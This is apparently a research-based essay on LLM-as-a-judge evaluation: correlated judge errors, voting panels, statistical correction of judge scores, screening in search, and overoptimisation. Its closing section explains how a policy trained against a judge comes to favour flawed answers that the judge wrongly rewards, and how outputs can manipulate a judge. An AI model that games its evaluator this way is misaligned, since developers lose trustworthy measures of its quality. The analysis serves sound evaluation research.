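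On a set of simple integrals, the judge accepted roughly 10% of wrong answers and rejected roughly 10% of right ones, yet the policy still improved. With these error rates, right answers earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favours right answers. This assumes that the errors are spread evenly. A judge could also have a 10% *false-positive rate* (the share of wrong answers it accepts) because it always accepts one kind of wrong answer. That kind would then earn the full reward every time, more than right answers earn on average.

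Simonds and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B write 9,000 practice integrals, solve them and grade its own solutions. It then scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition, which the team describes as an 8% improvement. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point lead is too small to matter. Using GPT-4o to judge a different version of Qwen produced a larger gain, from 50% to 67%. A judge could therefore help improve a model that already scored higher than it did on the exam.

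In both tasks, the question and answer contain everything needed to check the answer, and a short routine can test it against a definite standard. Small changes can remove this advantage. If a player claims that no combination of the numbers reaches 19, the judge has to search the combinations itself, which is as much work as solving the puzzle. Judging a catalyst recipe is no easier than predicting how the catalyst will behave, because the recipe doesn't show how selective the catalyst will be. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that models that reason better also tend to judge better, especially in mathematics and programming, which makes sense if judges often have to redo part of the work.

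Simonds and colleagues suggest that language models could also grade engineering designs, such as bolts. A judge could compare a bolt's dimensions with a written standard, but whether the bolt holds its load also depends on its metal and how it was made.

Business advice has no definite standard of correctness, and experts disagree about it. On *EuroExec*, two experts graded each answer from six language models, and DeepSeek V4-Pro graded the same answers with the same rubric and checklists. DeepSeek ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts but exaggerated the differences between them. On a five-point scale, the experts gave the best model an average of 4.14 and the weakest 3.04, while DeepSeek gave them 4.54 and 2.72.

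The judge's rankings of the answers agreed with an individual expert's more closely than the experts' rankings agreed with one another. The rank correlations were 0.47 and 0.34, which means that the judge and an expert put about 74% of pairs of answers in the same order, while two experts did so for about 67%. This is probably because individual experts differ a good deal and the judge is closer to their average view. Arnal and colleagues instead attribute the higher figure to the judge's more widely spread scores, but a rank correlation depends only on order, so spreading the scores can raise it only by breaking ties. Working from the experts' checklists, the judge was therefore about as useful in this test as another expert for ranking answers, but less reliable for deciding whether an answer met a fixed pass mark.

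### Blind spots

A *blind spot* is an error that a judge makes because it shares data, architecture or training with the policy. Suppose both models learned the boiling point of a solvent from web pages that give the wrong figure. The policy states that figure and the judge accepts it. The judge may catch other models' mistakes about the same solvent, so its overall accuracy can be high even though it misses the errors this policy tends to make.

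Language models appear to share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the team knew of no public link between them.

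Besides shared training, models may make the same errors because some wrong options tempt almost everyone, or because a mistake in the answer key makes good models appear wrong together. However, neither of these reasons explains why related models agree more. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and having the same base architecture with about 8. On Helm, coming from the same company was associated with only 2 points more.

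More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a judge from another provider, a common precaution, may therefore do little to reduce shared errors, and using a stronger judge may reduce them less than its accuracy suggests.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. If the judge and the model it was grading chose the same wrong option, the judge marked the answer as correct. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and in some cases the overstatement was much larger for models from their own provider. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer to the question is wrong.

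Judges may also favour text that resembles their own, as Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024. This *self-preference* did not cause the inflation that Kim and colleagues measured, because the judges in that study never read the other models' writing. In ordinary use, a judge could both accept a related model's mistake because it would have made the same one and favour the answer's style, and hiding the author's name prevents neither effect.

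### What a panel of judges can repair

Developers often combine the votes of several judges. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so the panel's error is 10.4%, about half that of one judge. If the judges always err together, the second and third votes add nothing and the error stays at 20%.

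Real panels fall in between. The middle column of the table shows a case in which all the judges are wrong on the same 10% of answers and make their other errors independently.

| Judges | Independent errors | Half of each judge's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 20% |

Voting can correct a careless misreading or one judge's odd preference because the other judges outvote it, but adding more judges can't correct the shared 10%. Requiring all the judges to approve an answer has the same limit and also rejects more good answers.

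A panel of judges that decides by majority vote can be wrong more often than any of its members. If each pair of judges in a panel of three errs together on a different 10% of answers, and the judges make no other errors, each judge is wrong on 20% of answers but the majority is wrong on 30%.

Researchers often summarise the overlap as a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

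effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only when the analysis ignored the shared errors.

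*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even more overlap in the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one statement implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

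The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points worse than its best member. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy or using a more elaborate statistical method recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct labels.

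Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it would be with independent judges. All nine models chose the same label for 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (about 9%) were wrong. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would almost never all agree on a wrong label.

Part of the overlap may come from models and people following different conventions. For example, the models labelled too many pairs as contradictions, which accounts for about half of the mistakes on pairs where all nine models were wrong. To control for difficulty, Kohli grouped the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, and this explained only 7% of the shortfall. But this method can't detect questions that are hard for models and easy for people.

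The panel still did better than its average member, which was right about 68% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best would therefore gain some accuracy from voting, though less than they might expect from the number of judges.

The number of effective votes is only a rough guide, because it ignores how the errors overlap. In the example above, where the judges err in pairs, the three are worth 1.7 votes and their majority is wrong 30% of the time. When all three share half their errors, they are worth 1.6 votes, but their majority is wrong only 13.1% of the time. Hossain and colleagues likewise find that the best voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most of the panel or concentrated in a smaller group. They recommend choosing the method on a small set of examples with trusted answers, so the panel still needs some real queries.

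Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlated with those of decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence, even when they used more effort. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading, and conventions that the human graders followed but the rubric never stated, but its data cannot separate them. A developer can correct for unstated conventions by improving the rubric, whereas shared training requires a more fundamentally different judge.

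### Errors that a judge misses without the evidence

Judges can also fail together because none of them has the deciding evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

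A judge with completely different training would miss the error too, so this is not a blind spot in the sense defined above, despite the paper's title.

Kumar and colleagues showed judges the same answers with and without the material the answers should have followed. The table reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

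| Items to judge | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from 11 datasets | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| Sentences in news summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to factual questions | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Replies in a dialogue | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

The ranges in the first row cover three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. The weakest judge with the source did far better than the strongest without it, so using the most expensive judge did not make up for the missing evidence. The small gains in the last two rows suggest that a judge may not use evidence well even when it has it, particularly in a long document.

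A judge most needs evidence when a fluent, consistent answer contradicts something outside the text. The team sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for them lies. Giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence lay entirely outside the answer. It lowered that share by 10 points when the evidence lay entirely within the answer, largely because of translations out of English, where the original text seemed to distract the judge. These averages are less reliable than the results in the first row of the table, because for some datasets another language model decided whether the judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked. In one dataset, a stricter matching rule removed the advantage of having the source.

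Missing evidence can also make a judge reject good work. Without the article, the judge of news summaries flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones.

A judge can find errors using only a small part of the source. In a test on question answering, the three sentences nearest to each claim made up 11% of the source, and with these alone the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. Replacing the source with an irrelevant one, taken from a different question, raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.

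Giving a judge a reference answer can make it more or less accurate, depending on the task. For factual questions with one correct answer, adding that answer to the source raised balanced accuracy by 0.05. For news summaries, adding a correct summary to the article lowered it from 0.769 to 0.618. Good summaries of the same article can include different facts, and the judge tended to reject true sentences that the reference summary left out.

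Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a system acts on a judge's complaints. A language model revised its own answers, without being trained, after receiving a report from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and an automatic procedure scored the results. The judge without evidence did not receive the instructions or requirements on the first task, or the problem on the arithmetic task.

| Share correct | Following instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic problems |
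|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a report from a judge without the evidence | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After a report from a judge with the evidence | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a request to revise, with no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a report based on the correct result | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction-following task, the judge without evidence produced worse results than no judge. Its reports led the model to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that it had already met, and the results got worse with each further round. In a follow-up, the judge received the user's general request but not the detailed requirements, and revision still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

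The arithmetic results show that giving a judge evidence is sometimes not enough to make its feedback useful. Although Gemini received the full problem, its reports led the model to correct 23 wrong solutions but introduce errors into 29 correct ones. A word problem has no simple reverse operation for checking the answer, as an integral does, so the judge has to work through the reasoning again. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received the same evidence, its reports raised the share of correct solutions by 5.7 points.

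## How many real measurements a proxy can save

A judge that makes mistakes can still reduce the number of real measurements a developer needs, as long as the developer takes some to correct the judge or to test what it selects. The size of the reduction depends on whether the task is estimation or search. *Estimation* means finding out how good something is, such as the share of a model's answers that experts would accept. *Search* means finding something good, such as a catalyst recipe that works. The same judge can save almost no measurements in estimation but a great many in search.

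### Correcting a judge's average

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 70% of them. Experts and the judge both grade another 100 answers, picked at random. The experts pass 64 and the judge passes 72, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on this sample. Subtracting 8 points from 70% gives an estimate that experts would pass 62% of the 10,000 answers.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the general form of this correction. Let s be the true score of an answer and j the judge's score. The judge alone grades N answers, and the experts and the judge both grade another n. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate as

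estimate = (average of j over the N answers) + (average of s − j over the n answers)

The second average removes the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. What remains is chance error, with variance

variance = Var(j)/N + Var(s − j)/n

Judge scores are easy to collect in large numbers, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The experts' grades alone would give a variance of Var(s)/n. The correction therefore helps only if s − j varies less than s, and with a poor judge s − j varies more.

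A refinement called PPI++ solves this problem by giving the judge's scores a weight, λ. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

estimate = (average of s over the n answers) + λ × (average of j over the N answers − average of j over the n answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With unlimited judge scores, the variance is

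[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, j) + λ² Var(j)] / n

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(s, j)/Var(j), where it equals (1 − ρ²) Var(s)/n and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. The n real labels then give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without a judge, so the judge reduces the number of real labels needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | ρ² | Largest possible saving | Real labels that can replace 1,000 |
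|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.1 times | 910 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.3 times | 750 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.7 times | 600 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 2 times | 500 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 5.3 times | 190 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 50 times | 20 |

This correlation is measured across the scores of a single model's individual answers. The high correlations between robot world models and real robots were measured across the average success rates of several policies, so they cannot be used in this formula.

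A limited supply of judge scores reduces the saving. If the judge grades N answers in total and experts grade n of them, the n expert labels are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) expert labels without a judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a study that would need 200 human ratings without a judge. With ρ² = 0.7, 65 human ratings are enough if there are 2,000 judge scores, and 100 are enough if there are 400. Even with unlimited judge scores, the study would still need 200 × 0.3 = 60 human ratings. Extra scores from a weak judge save very few ratings. In a study that would need 100 human ratings without a judge, with ρ² = 0.1, doubling the judge scores from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92.

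### Judges that are no better than the model they grade

Developers most need help with evaluation when a new model may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this situation a judge can at best halve the number of real labels. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- Each answer has a true score of 0 or 1, and the judge's score is also 0 or 1.
- The judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. If b is the model's true success rate, this means 0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b.
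- The developer chooses the answers to label uniformly at random.
- The estimation method is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the questions.

Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so the saving is at most a factor of two, even with unlimited judge scores.

An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge agrees with the truth on 90% of them. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model does. In a favourable case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so half its rejections are false alarms. This gives ρ² = 0.44 and a saving of 1.8 times. If the judge instead accepts some of the wrong answers, the saving is smaller.

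The team tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by using one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The possible saving stayed below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, GPT-4 chose the better of two answers and the team compared its choices with those of experts. The possible saving came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model it grades, so the limit still applies if both improve together.

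A judge can also report a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B saved more labels this way than with yes-or-no verdicts, but still fewer than half when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5. When it graded Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, it saved slightly more than half. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that report probabilities, but only for the PPI estimator, not for every unbiased method.

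Larger savings are possible when the conditions do not hold. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, which can happen when checking is easier than producing, as with the integrals in the previous section, the limit rises from two to four. It can also help to have experts label a larger share of the answers to the kinds of question where the judge is unreliable. In Kim's calculations, this reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 12.9% when the judge was good on one group of questions (ρ² = 0.8) and poor on another (ρ² = 0.1), but by barely 2% when the groups were more alike.

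A developer can also accept a little bias in return for less chance error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

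### Why high agreement is not enough

A judge's rate of agreement with people, which developers often report to justify using it, can be high even when the judge provides no information. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge ignores its answers and passes a random 90% of them. Of all answers, 81% are right and pass, and 1% are wrong and fail, so the judge agrees with the truth on 82%. Its average score also matches the model's true accuracy. Yet its verdicts have zero correlation with the truth, so it saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues show that such cases exist at every level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

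A developer who knew that the average was right could use it without any labels. But a judge's bias can differ between models, so the developer has to measure it again for each one. For the random judge, this takes as many labels as measuring the model's success rate directly.

Uncorrected judges can also rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and we use its answers as the key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 10 of the other 20 right and B gets 15. On those 20 questions, a model earns a point only when it is wrong, so A scores 90 and B scores 85, even though B is more accurate.

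| | True score | Score from the judge's key |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |
| A perfect model | 100 | 80 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the models get every question right that the judge gets right. Real models do not fit this pattern exactly. When Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on MMLU, provided the answer key for grading ten leading models, their ranking changed a lot but did not fully reverse.

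In the worst case, a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time overrates one model by 10 percentage points and underrates another by 10, so it is certain to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. To guarantee the right order for models that differ by 2 points, the judge would need more than 99% agreement.

### How good a judge has to be

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to find out when a corrected judge is worth the effort. The rule of thumb is that ρ² should be at least 0.4. At that level, each human label combined with the judge was worth about 1.5 labels without it, compared with a theoretical maximum of 1.67. At 0.6, it was worth about 2.3. Arawjo advises against using the judge when ρ² is below 0.2, because in the worst case the gain was only 6%. By the theorem, ρ² cannot exceed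 0.5 when the model being evaluated is better than its judge, so worthwhile savings in that case are limited to the narrow range between about 0.4 and 0.5.

The simulations also showed why judge scores need correction even when agreement looks excellent. Arawjo compared groups of equal quality and counted how often a statistical test on uncorrected judge scores reported a difference. On a five-point scale, these false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures. This is probably because the test detects a small, consistent bias more easily when the judge makes little random error.

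A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a constructed example, a student changes an AI interview coach so that its feedback is shorter and plainer. The judge is biased toward long answers, and across 60 sessions it scores the new version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. The student then grades 15 sessions by hand for each version. The judge's agreement with these grades is high, at 0.83, but using them to correct its scores puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, close to the 1.5-point improvement built into the data.

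*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found smaller benefits from judges. It estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Its correction for these errors uses the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the two shares are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the judge can help. None of the seven, which included Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the same number of human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower variance than this type of correction, so the Chatbot Arena result may understate what the same judges could save.

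The correction that Lee and colleagues use has a different advantage, which matters if a developer wants to reuse old labels. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An old model is right 25% of the time, and the judge passes 45% of its answers, which is 20 points too many. A new model is right 50% of the time, and the judge passes 60%, only 10 points too many. If the developer applies the old correction of 20 points, PPI puts the new model at 40% when the truth is 50%. Working from the two acceptance rates gives the correct figure:

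(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

This works only if the judge accepts the new model's right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. If the new model's mistakes are more persuasive, the developer needs new labels for either method.

### Screening candidates before testing them

A developer searching for a catalyst only needs the judge to produce a shortlist with a larger share of working recipes than a random sample, not an accurate average. Suppose one recipe in 1,000 works, and the judge accepts 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. The table shows the results for 100,000 recipes.

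| | Work | Don't work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Judge rejects | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Finding the 80 working recipes among those the judge accepts takes 5,075 real tests, or about 63 per success. Testing recipes at random takes 1,000 per success, so the judge saves 94% of the tests even though more than 98% of the recipes it accepts fail.

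The screen wrongly rejects a fifth of the successful recipes, so the developer has to generate and judge 1,250 recipes for each success instead of generating 1,000. Judging therefore has to be cheap. If judging a recipe cost three-quarters as much as testing it, the 1,250 judgments would use up everything saved by testing fewer recipes.

If p is the share of candidates that work, t the share of those that the judge accepts, and f the false-positive rate, then

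tests per success = 1 + (f/t) × (1 − p)/p

When successes are rare, reducing false positives matters most. Halving f to 2.5% lowers the number of tests from 63 to 32, while raising t from 80% to 100% lowers it only to 51.

The same judge is almost useless for estimating the share of recipes that work. Its squared correlation with the truth is ρ² = 0.012, so PPI saves only about 1% of the tests if the developer picks recipes to test at random. The developer can do better by testing accepted recipes at a higher rate than rejected ones and correcting for this in the estimate. If about 31% of the tests are on accepted recipes, each test is as informative as about 2.5 random ones. This is still far less than the nearly sixteenfold saving in search.

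### Measuring what a screen saves and loses

Measuring how many tests a shortlist saved requires a comparison with a search that did not use it. Laboratory confirmation that a shortlisted material works is not enough. The comparison search can require many tests. If one recipe in 1,000 works, a control group of 1,000 random recipes has a 37% chance of containing no successes.

The developer can also estimate t and f without new experiments by testing the judge on recipes that laboratories have already tried. If the judge accepts 40 of 50 recipes known to work, t is about 80%, with a standard error of about 6 points. If it accepts 50 of 1,000 known failures, f is about 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The developer can put t and f into the formula above, along with an estimate of p. This check is valid only if the new recipes resemble the old ones and the judge did not learn the old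 results during training.

A developer who tests only the recipes the judge accepts never sees the working ones it rejects. In the example, only about one rejected recipe in 4,700 works, so finding one by testing rejected recipes at random would take thousands of tests. The losses may also be uneven. A judge that rejects an unfamiliar family of materials could discard the best recipe while keeping 80% of the ordinary successes.

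### How searching against a judge reduces the gain

The 5% false-positive rate applies to recipes like those on which the developer measured it. But a search that repeatedly keeps the recipes the judge accepts and makes small changes to them will tend to produce more failures of the kinds the judge accepts. Suppose one recipe in 1,000 still works and the judge still accepts 80% of the successes.

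| Share of failures that the judge accepts | Real tests per success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13 |
| 5% | 63 |
| 20% | 251 |
| 50% | 625 |
| 80% | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1,250 |

Once the judge accepts failures as often as successes, screening saves nothing. Beyond that point, the accepted recipes are worse than a random selection.

A good search also makes working recipes more common, which can offset the loss. If the search raises the share of recipes that work from one in 1,000 to one in 100 but also raises the judge's false-positive rate from 5% to 50%, the developer still needs about 63 tests per success. Both effects raise the judge's acceptance rate, so that rate alone cannot show which is larger. The developer has to keep testing some accepted recipes to find out. Using the judge to train the program that proposes recipes makes this problem worse and can lead to overoptimisation.

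Whether a larger search remains useful also depends on real tests. Suppose a model gets one answer in ten right, and the judge again accepts 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A user samples N answers, picks an accepted one at random, and cannot test it.

| Answers sampled | Chance of choosing a right answer | Chance if the judge had no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 31% | 34% |
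| 20 | 60% | 81% |
| 100 | 64% | almost 100% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false positives lower this method's chance of success by at most N × f. With a few samples, an imperfect judge is therefore almost as good as one with no false positives. With many samples, the chance of success approaches a limit equal to the share of accepted answers that are right, which is 64% here. A developer who can test accepted candidates does not face this limit, because each failed test removes a false positive and the search can continue.

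### Cheap and expensive tests in program search

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to search for better computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs.
2. The system picks programs from its database and asks language models to modify them.
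3. It compiles the new programs, and the evaluator scores and ranks them.
4. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, where they can serve as starting points for further changes.

The language models can propose many bad programs without harming the search, because the search keeps programs based on their scores. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evaluator is fixed code that runs each program and returns a number. If the developer has written this code correctly, it is an exact checker and does not produce the false positives that a learned judge can. The system can therefore try many candidates without human grading.

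The same work also reduces how often the language model must be called. AlphaEvolve usually wrote a program that searched for mathematical constructions, rather than writing a construction directly. The program could try many constructions with little compute, so a single suggestion from the language model could produce a large number of candidates.

When the evaluation itself takes a lot of resources, developers can use a *cascade*, in which candidates must pass a less demanding test first. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) did this with OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve, to improve prompts for evaluating AI agents. The system first ran each new prompt twice on one record of an agent's work. Only prompts that scored above 0.01 went on to the full evaluation, which consisted of five runs on each of 15 records.

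The short test takes 2 runs and the full evaluation another 75. If half the prompts fail the short test, the average falls from 75 runs per prompt to 39.5, a saving of 47%. If every prompt passes, the short test adds less than 3% to the number of runs. The low threshold removes prompts that barely work, so it should reject few good ones. A higher threshold would save more runs, but two runs on one record are a noisy measure, so the system would reject more good prompts by chance.

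This cascade differs from screening catalysts with a language model because its first test is a small sample of the full test. The result can be wrong by chance or because the sample is unrepresentative, but both tests measure the same thing. A language model's assessment of a catalyst can contain the same error however many times the developer repeats the query.

### Combining calculations with experiments

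A fixed screen makes all its decisions before the real tests begin, whereas *multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation* makes them as the search proceeds. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to choose the next experiment, as the Flex-Cat laboratory does. The multi-fidelity version also chooses whether to run the real experiment or an approximation that uses fewer resources, such as a calculation. Its model estimates how the two kinds of result are related, so a calculation can improve the predictions for experiments that nobody has run. The real results also show where the calculations are misleading.

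*Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) tested when this helps by comparing it with ordinary Bayesian optimisation on three chemistry and materials problems, then making the cheap source worse for one of them. The table shows the cost of a cheap query relative to an expensive one, and R², a measure of how well the cheap results predict the expensive ones. The *discount* is positive when the cheap source lowers the cost of the search and negative when it raises it.

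| Problem | Relative cost of a cheap query | R² | Best discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covalent organic frameworks (porous crystals) | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Energy of dissolving a molecule | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Polarisability of a molecule | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Polarisability, with a worse cheap source | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

With the worse source, the discount depended heavily on the rule for choosing the next measurement. One kind of rule gave the 0.07 in the table, and another gave −1, meaning that using that source did serious harm.

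In the three original problems, 60% to 80% of the queries went to the cheap source. For two of them, the search made about four cheap queries for each expensive one. At a relative cost of 0.065, four cheap queries add only 26% to the cost of an expensive query. At 0.5, they cost as much as two expensive queries, so they have to provide much more information to be worthwhile.

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend the method when a cheap query costs less than about a tenth of a real one and R² is above 0.8. These thresholds are rough guides, because the team chose the three problems for which good cheap sources existed. Developers may not know R² before they start, but they can estimate it from the first few experiments. On two artificial test problems, the method had no advantage very early in the search or at the very end.

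The R² threshold is much stricter than the 0.4 that Arawjo recommends for estimation. The two figures come from different tasks and are not directly comparable, but developers have good reason to be more careful in a search. In estimation, PPI++ can reduce a poor judge's weight to almost zero, which leaves the developer with an ordinary estimate from the real labels. In a search, a misleading calculation can use up the budget and send real experiments to the wrong materials, and the developer cannot get those experiments back.

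## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge

A developer who tests the candidates a judge has shortlisted can discard the ones it wrongly accepted. When the judge's score is the reward in training, nothing removes these mistakes, so the policy learns to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, much as it exploits errors in a simulator.

### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose a policy produces three kinds of answer. Half its answers are good, and the judge scores them 0.8. Almost all the others are bad and score 0.1. One answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it worthless to the user, but the judge scores it 1. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

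| Round | Good | Bad | Flawed | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 98.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 90.2% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 55.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 0.89 |
| 40 | 14.4% | 0.0% | 85.6% | 0.97 |
| 50 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.00 |

Training works well for about ten rounds because the judge correctly scores good answers above bad ones. By then the policy gives few bad answers, and it can raise its score further only by replacing good answers with flawed ones that the judge scores higher. The judge's average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees no sign of trouble.

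Making the flaw 1,000 times rarer only about doubles the time flawed answers take to overtake good ones. They do so after 31 rounds if the flaw starts in one answer in 1,000, and after 66 if it starts in one in a million. A check of 1,000 random answers would almost certainly miss the rarer flaw. In actual training, though, the policy has to produce a flawed answer before an update can reinforce it, so a very rare flaw may never spread.

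### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) to reward models. It has four kinds of effect:

- *Regressional*: the judge's score is the true quality plus random noise, so answers with very high scores are partly just lucky.
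- *Extremal*: training pushes the outputs outside the range of the judge's training data, where the score no longer follows quality.
- *Causal*: the judge relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, so increasing the feature does not improve the answers.
- *Adversarial*: the policy produces outputs that manipulate the judge.

Answer length can produce more than one of these effects. Suppose the informative answers in the judge's training data are usually longer, so the judge learns to reward length. A policy that pads its answers without adding information then produces a causal effect. Suppose instead that length itself improves answers up to 500 words and worsens them beyond that, but the judge's training data contains few answers over 500 words. A policy that writes 2,000-word answers then produces an extremal effect.

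The case of pure noise has an exact formula. If the true quality X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed, with averages μ_X and μ_Z, then an answer that scores s has

expected quality = μ_X + (s − μ_X − μ_Z) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

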